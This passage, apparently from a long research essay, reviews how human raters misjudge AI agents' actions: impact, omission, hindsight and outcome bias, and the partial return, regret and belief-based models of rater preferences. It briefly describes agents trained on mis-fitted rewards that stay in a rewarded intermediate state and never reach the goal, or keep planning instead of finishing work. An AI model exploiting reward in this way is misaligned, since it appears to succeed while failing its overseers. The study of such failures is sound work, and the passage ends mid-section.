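Studies of impact bias typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, the researchers ask participants how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that many people misunderstand the first question. Having just imagined the event, participants predict how they will feel when they think about it, and the researchers then compare that prediction with participants' overall mood.

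Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. One to three days after he won, supporters of his opponent, John McCain, who were asked how happy they were in general were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. But another group of McCain supporters, who were asked how happy they were *about Obama's victory*, gave answers that matched their predictions. In a separate study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had understood it to be about the election.

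An experiment with exam grades tested whether clearer wording would help. The figures below, on a scale from 1 to 9, are for students who received a lower grade than they expected.

| What the students predicted | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| General happiness, usual wording | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| General happiness, after clarifying questions | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Happiness about the grade | 4.3 | 4.0 |

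The clarifying questions asked how the students would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These questions cut the error in predicting general happiness by about two-thirds. Predictions of feelings about the grade showed no significant error on average.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated the strength of their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, by 0.37 when they asked about the event after a delay, and by close to zero when they asked about the event immediately.

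Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, miscoded or misclassified others, and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. They also argued that the new experiments' results could be explained in other ways. Their recalculations raised the estimate for questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 when the questions were asked after a delay, and from about zero to 0.50 when they were asked immediately afterwards.

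Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They defended their coding and pointed out that the overestimate was still largest for general questions after a delay. Part of the dispute was over what counts as a delay, so they ran another experiment. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, and rated it 4.9 out of 9. Readers of the full article reported 4.3 immediately afterwards, which was not significantly different, but other readers reported 2.9 after a neutral two-minute video.

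Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness later. They disagree about whether people also exaggerate how they will feel when the event is on their minds. The election and exam experiments are better evidence than either version of the combined analysis, because they changed the question but kept the event the same. The experiments support Levine's view, though only for students and two kinds of event.

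A later study that also asked about the event itself found errors that impact bias does not predict. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, had 295 people predict how they would feel about a personal event four weeks away, then telephoned them within eight hours of the event. They predicted an average of 7.0 and reported 7.5 on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). Both pleasant and unpleasant events turned out better than expected, though impact bias would suggest this only for unpleasant ones.

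A rating form should therefore make clear which feeling the rater has to predict. Raters are less likely to exaggerate when asked "How upset will the user be on finding that the file is gone?" than when asked "How much will this affect the user's month?" That alone doesn't make the first question the right one to ask, but Levine and colleagues do defend using intense, infrequent feelings in decisions. They point out that parents who have lost a child may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, which is no reason to take less care of their other children. The designer has to decide whether v should measure the worst moments, the overall effect or both.

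### Ranking outcomes and judging their size

Predictions can be wrong about how strongly people will feel and still be informative. The psychologists Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants who had both predicted and reported their feelings about the same event. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the average prediction missed the average feeling. Participants were more accurate in relative terms, because those who expected to feel worse than other people tended to do so.

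That relative accuracy was modest, with Levine and colleagues giving an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings. If both follow bell curves, then when two people's predictions differ, the one who expects to feel better will do so about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the 2008 election study, the correlation for feelings about Obama's victory was 0.89, which corresponds to 85%. But that sample combined his supporters and opponents, so much of the correlation reflects people knowing which side they were on.

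Mathieu and Gosling compared different people facing the same event, while a rater usually compares two outcomes for the same user. The rater will plausibly also rank the outcomes correctly more often than they predict how much each will matter to the user, but this is an inference from their result.

Suppose an agent could delete either of two sets of backups. Each deletion frees space worth 1 unit and has a 1% chance of causing a loss, of 50 units for the first set and 80 for the second. A rater who feels both losses as twice their size makes these errors:

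| Action | True value | Rater's value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first set | +0.5 | 0 |
| Delete the second set | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 0 |

The rater correctly prefers deleting the first set to deleting the second, but would score both deletions too low if asked to rate each on a scale. The same error affects a pairwise comparison between deleting the second set and deleting nothing, where the rater wrongly prefers deleting nothing.

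Exaggeration can also affect a reward model even when every ranking is right on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, increasing the difference in reward between two options from 1 to 2 raises the better option's chance of being chosen from 73% to 88%. If a rater perceives every difference as twice its actual size, and the random variation in their judgments stays the same, the fitted rewards will be twice as far apart as they should be.

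### Predicting what an outcome means to someone else

Paid raters have to predict the feelings of people whose lives they don't share. The closest well-tested parallel comes from medicine, where healthy people and patients rate life with the same condition. In *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson cite research on kidney dialysis that used a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 1, perfect health. The general public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

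Patients might give higher ratings because they use the scale differently. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded their moods several times a day for a week, which reduced that problem. The patients' moods were not much worse than the healthy people's, although healthy people expected that being on dialysis would make them far less happy.

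The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) suggests that people misjudge how happy a blind person is because they imagine how they themselves would feel, and imagine *becoming* blind instead of *being* blind. A rater may similarly judge a permanent change to a user's software by how annoying it would be on the first morning.

But patients' ratings may not be correct either. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients knew both conditions, and they rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. They may have misremembered it, or current patients may have forgotten what they were missing. Users who have grown used to a worse product could also forget what they are missing,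 so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the change was harmless.

Ubel and colleagues also tried to correct the public's estimates. In 2001 they reported that healthy people's ratings did not rise after exercises meant to counter focalism by drawing attention to parts of life that a condition does not affect. They had more success in *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), where they asked people to recall a difficult experience and consider whether their feelings about it had grown stronger or weaker over time. Afterwards, people gave higher estimates of quality of life with paraplegia. For lasting changes, a question about adaptation may therefore work better than a version of the football fans' diary.

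### Judging action more harshly than inaction

Deciding whether to approve an action means comparing it with doing nothing. Omission bias can distort this comparison, because it leads people to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron found that many people would not give a hypothetical child a vaccine that could itself cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child.

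The effect also appears in moral judgments. In one scenario from *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to, or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, although the intention and result were the same. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the study with 313 people and again found the effect.

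The evidence for omission bias in decisions is weaker. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that flawed questions had exaggerated the bias in the vaccine studies, and found little of it with revised questions. A meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) estimated the overall effect at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. They found a stronger effect for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and some signs of publication bias. Raters may therefore show more omission bias when asked "Was it wrong of the agent to do this?" than when asked "Which of these should happen?"

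A high refusal rate doesn't prove omission bias, because waiting is often sensible when an action can't be undone. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, distinguishes omission bias from sensible caution by reversing what happens by default. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down an injured deer only if asked. In the other, the friend will do so unless stopped. Someone who cares only about the outcome should intervene in one version and not the other. Intervening in neither counts as omission bias, and intervening in both counts as action bias.

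The same method would work with human raters. Half of them could decide whether an agent should delete a set of backups, and the other half whether it should cancel a scheduled deletion of the same backups. If the facts are otherwise identical, the share who want the backups kept should be the same in both groups. A higher share in the first group would mean the default had influenced the decision.

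### Using the reports of people who have been there

A designer can replace some of the rater's imagination with another person's experience, a method called surrogation. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The average error was about half as large among women who saw the other woman's rating. Even so, most of the women thought the profile and photograph would have been more useful.

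Because of that mistrust, raters who see both a detailed description of the user and a plain figure from earlier users may rely on the description. It may be better to show raters the figure first and have them explain why before they depart from it, just as a rating form can start from a recorded failure rate when raters estimate likelihood.

Earlier users also have to resemble the present one. The women in the speed-dating experiment were students at the same university, whereas users of the same software may have little else in common. If only angry users answer a follow-up survey, the harm will look larger than it usually is. A survey that asks how satisfied people are "these days" will miss losses that still bother them whenever they think about what they lost.

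In the backups example, suppose a rater puts the possible loss at 100 units, while companies that have lost such files put it at 50. At 100, the rater is indifferent between deleting the backups and keeping them. If the rater moves halfway towards the companies' figure, to 75, the score for deletion rises to +0.25, which is enough for the rater to approve it.

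## Predicting what the AI will do next

A rater who judges every outcome's likelihood and importance correctly can still give a wrong score by misjudging what the AI will do next. In the backups example, the right score depended on whether the agent would first check that nobody still needed the files.

Raters who score clips for training face the same problem. A short clip of a robot in mid-stride, like those Christiano and colleagues used, doesn't show whether the robot is about to fall, so raters have to imagine what happens next. Researchers have proposed several models of how raters do this. The choice of model affects training because the learning algorithm uses it to infer raters' preferences from the clips they choose.

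### Three ways to value a clip

A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run of an agent, and a segment is a piece cut from it. The simplest model assumes that raters add up the rewards within the segment and ignore everything afterwards. This sum is the partial return:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Here r is the reward at each step and T is the number of steps. Christiano and colleagues assumed this model, and most later work has followed them.

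Two other models take the future into account. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn, on average, from situation s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the same total if the agent takes action a first and behaves as well as possible after that. The change in expected return is the reward earned in the segment plus any improvement in the agent's prospects:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

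Regret, which here measures the quality of decisions and has nothing to do with feelings, adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a model of raters' choices. To predict a choice, a researcher replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with either the change in expected return or regret with a minus sign. These are equal if every action has a fixed result, but they differ when the result depends on chance, as it does with the backups.

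Suppose the agent has one opportunity to delete them. Deletion is the better choice, so V at the start is its expected value, +0.5.

| What the segment shows | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes, and the clip ends at once | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent deletes, and nobody ever needs a file | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Agent deletes, and somebody needs a file | −49 | −49.5 | 0 |
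| Agent leaves the backups alone | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the clip ends right after the deletion, the deletion's partial return is +1, the same score that a rater who overlooks the possible loss would give. Regret is zero however the deletion turns out, because deleting was the right decision. The other two quantities depend on luck, so raters who based their judgments on them would show outcome bias.

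### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out heading for a crash but ends up with only a scrape.

In an invented example, a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The crash clip ends just before the impact, when nothing can prevent it, so its partial return is 0. The escape clip includes the scrape, so its partial return is −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who cared only about partial return would choose the crash clip 73% of the time.

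The regret model makes the opposite prediction, that practically everyone would choose the escape. The car in the crash clip started out safe, with a value of 0, and ended with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The car in the escape clip started where a scrape was the best possible result, and it got only a scrape, so its regret is 0.

### Which model fits people's choices

To compare the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, each coin added $1, and each roadblock subtracted $1. The workers learned these rules partly by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short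 segments of its driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

Each model's fit is measured by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made. The last column below converts the loss into a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
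|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The researchers deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares, so people could not have followed the regret model exactly.

Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. This is more direct evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip.

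The choice of model also affected the agents that the researchers trained on these judgments. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there was a lot of data, though the regret model almost always led to slightly better driving. The regret model also succeeded more often when there was little data.

The partial return model also needed extra comparisons to train a good agent. If raters compare segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. A reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step therefore fit the same choices, but an agent that earns +1 per step will avoid its destination forever. Knox and colleagues addressed this by collecting extra comparisons, including some with segments that ended early. Without them, the agent trained under the partial return model did worse than one that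 moved at random.

These differences between preference models matter most for agents that carry out long tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) says that most language model training treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences.

### Mistaking a forecast for a goal

If raters choose clips partly for what they expect to happen next, an algorithm that assumes they judge by partial return will assign reward to situations just because raters expect a good outcome to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the results can be, using an example with only three situations.

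An agent in a waiting stage gets no reward and has a small chance at each step of moving on to a preparation stage, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to waiting. Suppose the goal gives 20 units and the chance of leaving the waiting stage is 1 in 15 at each step. An agent that always moves straight from preparation to the goal spends an average of 15 steps waiting, 1 preparing and 1 at the goal, so it earns 19 units every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step.

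Raters who compare single steps will rate preparation highly because the goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the fitted reward for each situation equals its value, which includes everything the raters expect to follow. The agent can then collect the high reward for preparation repeatedly by staying in that situation. It never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

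The raters in this example predict the future perfectly, so the failure comes entirely from the algorithm, which treats their predictions as goals. Similarly, raters who like to see an agent draw up a plan, because plans usually lead to finished work, could train an agent that keeps planning. But the proof covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to mix goals and forecasts less neatly.

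One remedy is to estimate the raters' forecasts separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that raters score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V_b(s_T)$$

The last term is the future reward the rater believes will follow, given how they imagine the world and the agent will behave, so it can be wrong, unlike V in the regret model.

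Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. The rater compares a clip of it taking one step left, away from the treasure, with a clip of it taking two steps towards the treasure. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the two steps, but one who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will prefer the single step. If an algorithm uses the correct grid, which doesn't wrap around, and assumes the rater does too, it will infer from a preference for the single step that the rater wants the robot to be at the left edge. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute that preference to a mistaken belief about the grid.

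Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated raters who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered nearly the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also worked out which combinations of rater and algorithm would recover the right goals with unlimited data.

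| How raters choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model is the most robust of the three, but it doesn't help if raters judge decisions by regret and misunderstand the situation. The main proof also assumes that raters expect the effects of any one segment to fade eventually, which poorly fits actions that can't be undone, such as destroying the only copy of a file.

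A simpler precaution is to compare segments that end in the same situation. The expected future is then the same for both, so the rater's forecast doesn't affect the comparison. This made learning faster in the simulations. It works for comparing two routes to the same place, but not for choosing between deleting backups and keeping them, because there the rater has to judge the difference in what follows.

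### Beliefs about the agent's ability

The regret model assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes that raters instead imagine what they think this particular agent will do. For example, a narrow cliff road may be the best route for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a driver who swerves.

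In their belief-based model, the probability of choosing segment A over segment B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(G(A) - G(B))}}, \qquad G = \sum_t \gamma^t \left[ Q_b(s_t, a_t) - V_b(s_t) \right]$$

Q and V are defined as before, except that the subscript b means they are calculated for the behaviour the rater expects instead of the best possible behaviour. The number α sets how consistently the rater follows these values. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If the rater expects the best possible behaviour, this model becomes the regret model.

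Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. After the risky action, the agent must choose again between an option that wins 10 and one that loses 10. If the agent picks the losing option with probability p, the risky action is worth 10 − 20p. A rater who expects perfect play values the risky action at +10 and prefers it to the safe one. If the agent actually picks the losing option 60% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, and the rater has taught the agent to choose the worse action. A rater can also be too pessimistic. If the agent errs only 10% of the time but the rater expects 60%, the rater will steer it away from an action worth +8.

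The paper also limits how much such a mistake can cost. Let δ be the gap between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the estimate that would lead to the best trained agent. If the rater makes this error about one action in one situation, then

$$J_{\text{trained}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is the agent's expected total reward. With an error of 2 units and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 20 units. With a discount factor of 0.99 it could be 200, because the agent may repeat the mistake at every step.

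The bound assumes that raters compare single steps and follow their beliefs without random error, and that training produces an agent that matches every comparison exactly. Dandekar and colleagues extend it to several errors by using the largest δ. But if a rater overvalues one action and undervalues its alternative in the same situation, the two errors can distort the comparison by twice the largest δ, so doubling the bound is safer.

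A simulation tested a less tidy form of training. An agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 200 while avoiding two cliff squares with a penalty of 200. Some of its moves were random, and simulated raters chose between its trajectories while assuming a particular level of randomness. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Randomness assumed by the rater | True: 0 | True: 0.1 | True: 0.3 | True: 0.5 |
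|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns, though by only a small margin when the true level was 0.3. When the true level was 0.1, raters did better by assuming a flawless agent than by assuming the true level. For the most erratic agent, assuming a level of 0.1 was worse than assuming 0, so a smaller error did not always do less harm. The simulation supports the general idea that raters should take a clumsy agent's limits into account, but more accurate beliefs did not always produce a better agent.

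### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about ability change what people choose. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

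The researchers analysed 46 people per group after running attention checks and removing a few people at random to make the groups equal. Those who had watched the crashes preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had watched the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, so if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will be the more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

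The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so it is unclear whether hesitant raters would respond the same way. Neither group that watched a video differed significantly from the control group, so the study can't show whether the crashes made people cautious, the safe driving made them bold, or both. The researchers didn't train a car on these choices, so they can't say which group's choices would have produced better driving.

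The effect may have another explanation. Watching a crash makes crashes easier to picture, which can make them seem more likely whoever is driving. It may also make people care more about safety. Participants who saw the crashes described the car's skills less favourably in their written comments, which suggests that the videos did change their view of the car. But a cleaner test would also show some people a different car having the same crashes.

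Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them how it currently behaves. This can help only if the examples are representative. A developer who shows only successful runs would repeat the safe-driving condition of the experiment, and would probably get bolder choices from raters than the agent's real ability justifies.

### Today's agent or tomorrow's

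Even a rater with good information has to decide which version of the agent to imagine. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a model that lies between partial return and regret. It assumes that raters add up the rewards in a segment and then add their estimate of what the *current* agent will earn afterwards:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat{Q}(s_L, a_L)$$

L is the length of the segment, and the last term is the rater's estimate of the future. Partial return leaves the future out, while regret requires the rater to know the best possible behaviour, which people often don't know. Assmus and colleagues ask only that raters extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching, for example that a robot walking towards its goal will probably keep going.

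In the model, longer segments also limit how much a rater's misjudgment of the future can affect the score. If the rater's estimate is off by at most ν, the score of a segment of L steps changes by at most γ^(L−1) × ν, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5-step segment passes on up to 81% of the error, a 20-step segment 38%, and a 50-step segment 8%. But if raters can watch only a fixed number of steps in total, longer segments mean fewer comparisons and more random error. In simulated robot tasks, the best length increased with the amount raters could watch, as the theory predicts.

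The raters in these tests were simulated, and they estimated the future from what happened in the rest of the run, which a person watching a clip couldn't know. The benefit of longer clips also depends on discounting. If a file lost next year matters as much as one lost today, a longer clip reduces a rater's error about next year only if it is long enough to show the loss.

Assmus and colleagues have raters imagine the agent as it is now, whereas Dandekar and colleagues argue that the ideal belief depends on the agent that training can produce. The right choice plausibly depends on how the score will be used. A user approving a deletion today needs to predict what today's agent will do. A score used for training, however, will shape a later version of the agent. A rater who marks down the cliff road because the current car swerves may teach a car that will soon drive straight to be too cautious.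 Neither study compared these two instructions with human raters.

### Getting raters to follow a chosen model

Instead of looking for a model that fits raters, a developer can try to make raters fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery van:

- displaying each segment's partial return or regret while people compared the clips;
- training people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose;
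- changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The researchers also repeated the training experiment with a new task, in which people learned a rule on the van and then used it to judge a spaceship. The table shows the share of choices that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

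| Method | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Different question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the quantity worked for both models, but a developer could rarely do this. Calculating either quantity requires the true reward, and a developer who knew the true reward wouldn't need raters. Training also worked for both models when people judged the task they had trained on. Changing the question significantly increased agreement only with partial return.

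Training in regret had no measurable effect on choices in the new task. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0). But they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8), so they don't seem to have rejected it. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained control group's choices already agreed with regret 73% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but have not tested this.

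Raters can follow a preference model closely without producing a better agent. People trained in partial return on the original task followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly. This was probably because of the problem with constant rewards that Knox and colleagues had found, since the new data contained too few segments that ended early. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included such segments.

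The p-values in the training and question experiments also understate the uncertainty. The statistical tests treated several hundred choices per group as independent observations, although only nine or ten people made them, and choices by the same person tend to be similar.

The van's moves had fixed results in all of these experiments, so regret and the change in expected return gave the same answers. To separate them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was worth the risk only when the van was far from its destination. One group of ten answered the question about better decision-making, which should favour regret. Another ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which should favour the change in expected return because it draws attention to where the van ends up.

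Neither question significantly moved people towards the intended model. Agreement with the regret model was actually lower among people asked about decision-making (61%) than in the control group (66%), though not significantly. The question about which path to start with had a significant but unintended effect, making people's choices fit the regret model better. Most actions by real agents also depend partly on chance, so a developer can't tell from a question's wording alone whether raters will judge the decision or the result.

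## Scoring once the outcome is known

A rater who waits for the results doesn't have to guess whether somebody will need a deleted backup. But designers usually want the score to show whether deleting it was a good decision, which depends on what the agent could have known beforehand.

Knowing the result can distort this judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable or likely once it is known. Outcome bias means rating the same decision better or worse depending on how it turned out. Suppose a company needs a file that was in the deleted backups. The true chance of this was 1%, low enough to make deletion worthwhile. A rater with hindsight bias now thinks the chance was 4%, which would have made deletion a mistake. A rater with outcome bias may accept the 1% and still mark the agent down, so telling raters the true odds can correct only hindsight bias.

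### Knowing an outcome makes it seem likelier

The classic experiments on hindsight bias are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. People read about little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each possible ending had been. Those who first read a report of how the event had ended gave that ending a higher probability than those who read no report, even when the report was false. The report also changed which facts in the description seemed relevant, and people were largely unaware of its influence.

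The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated one of his experiments with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists that success and two later failures. The bias has appeared in too many studies to dismiss, but a designer can't assume it will be a particular size in a new rating task.

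Hindsight bias can reverse. Psychologists distinguish three forms of it: an outcome may seem more inevitable, it may seem more foreseeable, and people may misremember their predictions as closer to what happened. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured all three in 91 German adults. Participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as baking a cake for a birthday party. After learning how each situation ended, they rated the ending as 12.6 points out of 100 *less* foreseeable than before, and 8.5 points less inevitable. Both ratings fell further after bad endings. Yet the same people's memories of their predictions moved 7.2 points towards the actual ending.

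The participants had mostly expected things to go well, and the stories didn't explain why some went badly. Groß and Bayen suggest that people struggled to find explanations, which normally make an outcome seem inevitable. If so, a rater who reads an incident report that explains how each step led to the next may show more hindsight bias than a user whose files vanish without explanation, though that comparison would need its own test.

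*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) tested whether people can set aside an outcome they already know. In the experiment, 90 people judged the probability of two possible results in scenarios such as an attempt to weaken a hurricane with chemicals. Without outcome information, they gave the actual result an average probability of 49.8%. When they were told the result but asked to answer as if they didn't know it, the average was 58.9%. When they then saw the same scenario with the result removed, the average fell to 49.2%.

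On average, then, people's estimates went all the way back to the foresight estimate. Asking them to ignore the result was not enough while it was still on the page. But 49% is also close to what people would give if they defaulted to an even split between two possibilities, so the experiment doesn't show that they could recover a foresight estimate of 1% or 90%. Two weeks later, the 64 people who came back gave estimates similar to their last answer. Raters who score the same case repeatedly may therefore keep repeating an earlier answer, whether or not it was biased.

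### The same decision looks worse after bad luck

Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, in an experiment with only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of it online with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

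Even if the 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, the decision adds almost four years on average, because 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8. Participants then learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
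|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Each participant saw only one outcome, as a rater normally would. They also had to correctly answer a question about the 8% risk before giving a rating, so a mistaken belief about the general odds can't easily explain the difference. Some may still have concluded that this particular patient had been at higher risk.

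People also disagreed more after a failure. The standard deviation of ratings of the physician was 1.55 after a failed operation and 0.84 after a successful one. Scores for failed actions in a rating scheme could therefore be noisier as well as lower.

Most participants thought outcomes should count when judging a decision. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, and they still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Because the group was so small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations. The result suggests that a rater who rejects outcome bias in principle can still show it.

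The replication used a single story. Because every rater knew the outcome, the results can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. A study could test this by including a group of raters who aren't told the outcome.

Outcome bias can also make a reckless agent look good if the harm it risks is rare. Suppose an agent deletes backups that have a 4% chance of containing a needed file. If raters judged by results but scored each harmless deletion +1 and each loss −49, the average would still be −1. With only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they can't record how large the rare loss is, so the agent would get 96% approval for a bad policy.

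### Judging a precaution before and after an accident

Jurors in negligence cases face much the same problem as hindsight raters, because they have to decide after an accident whether a precaution would have been reasonable before it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, compared foresight and hindsight in an experiment with 76 Stanford students.

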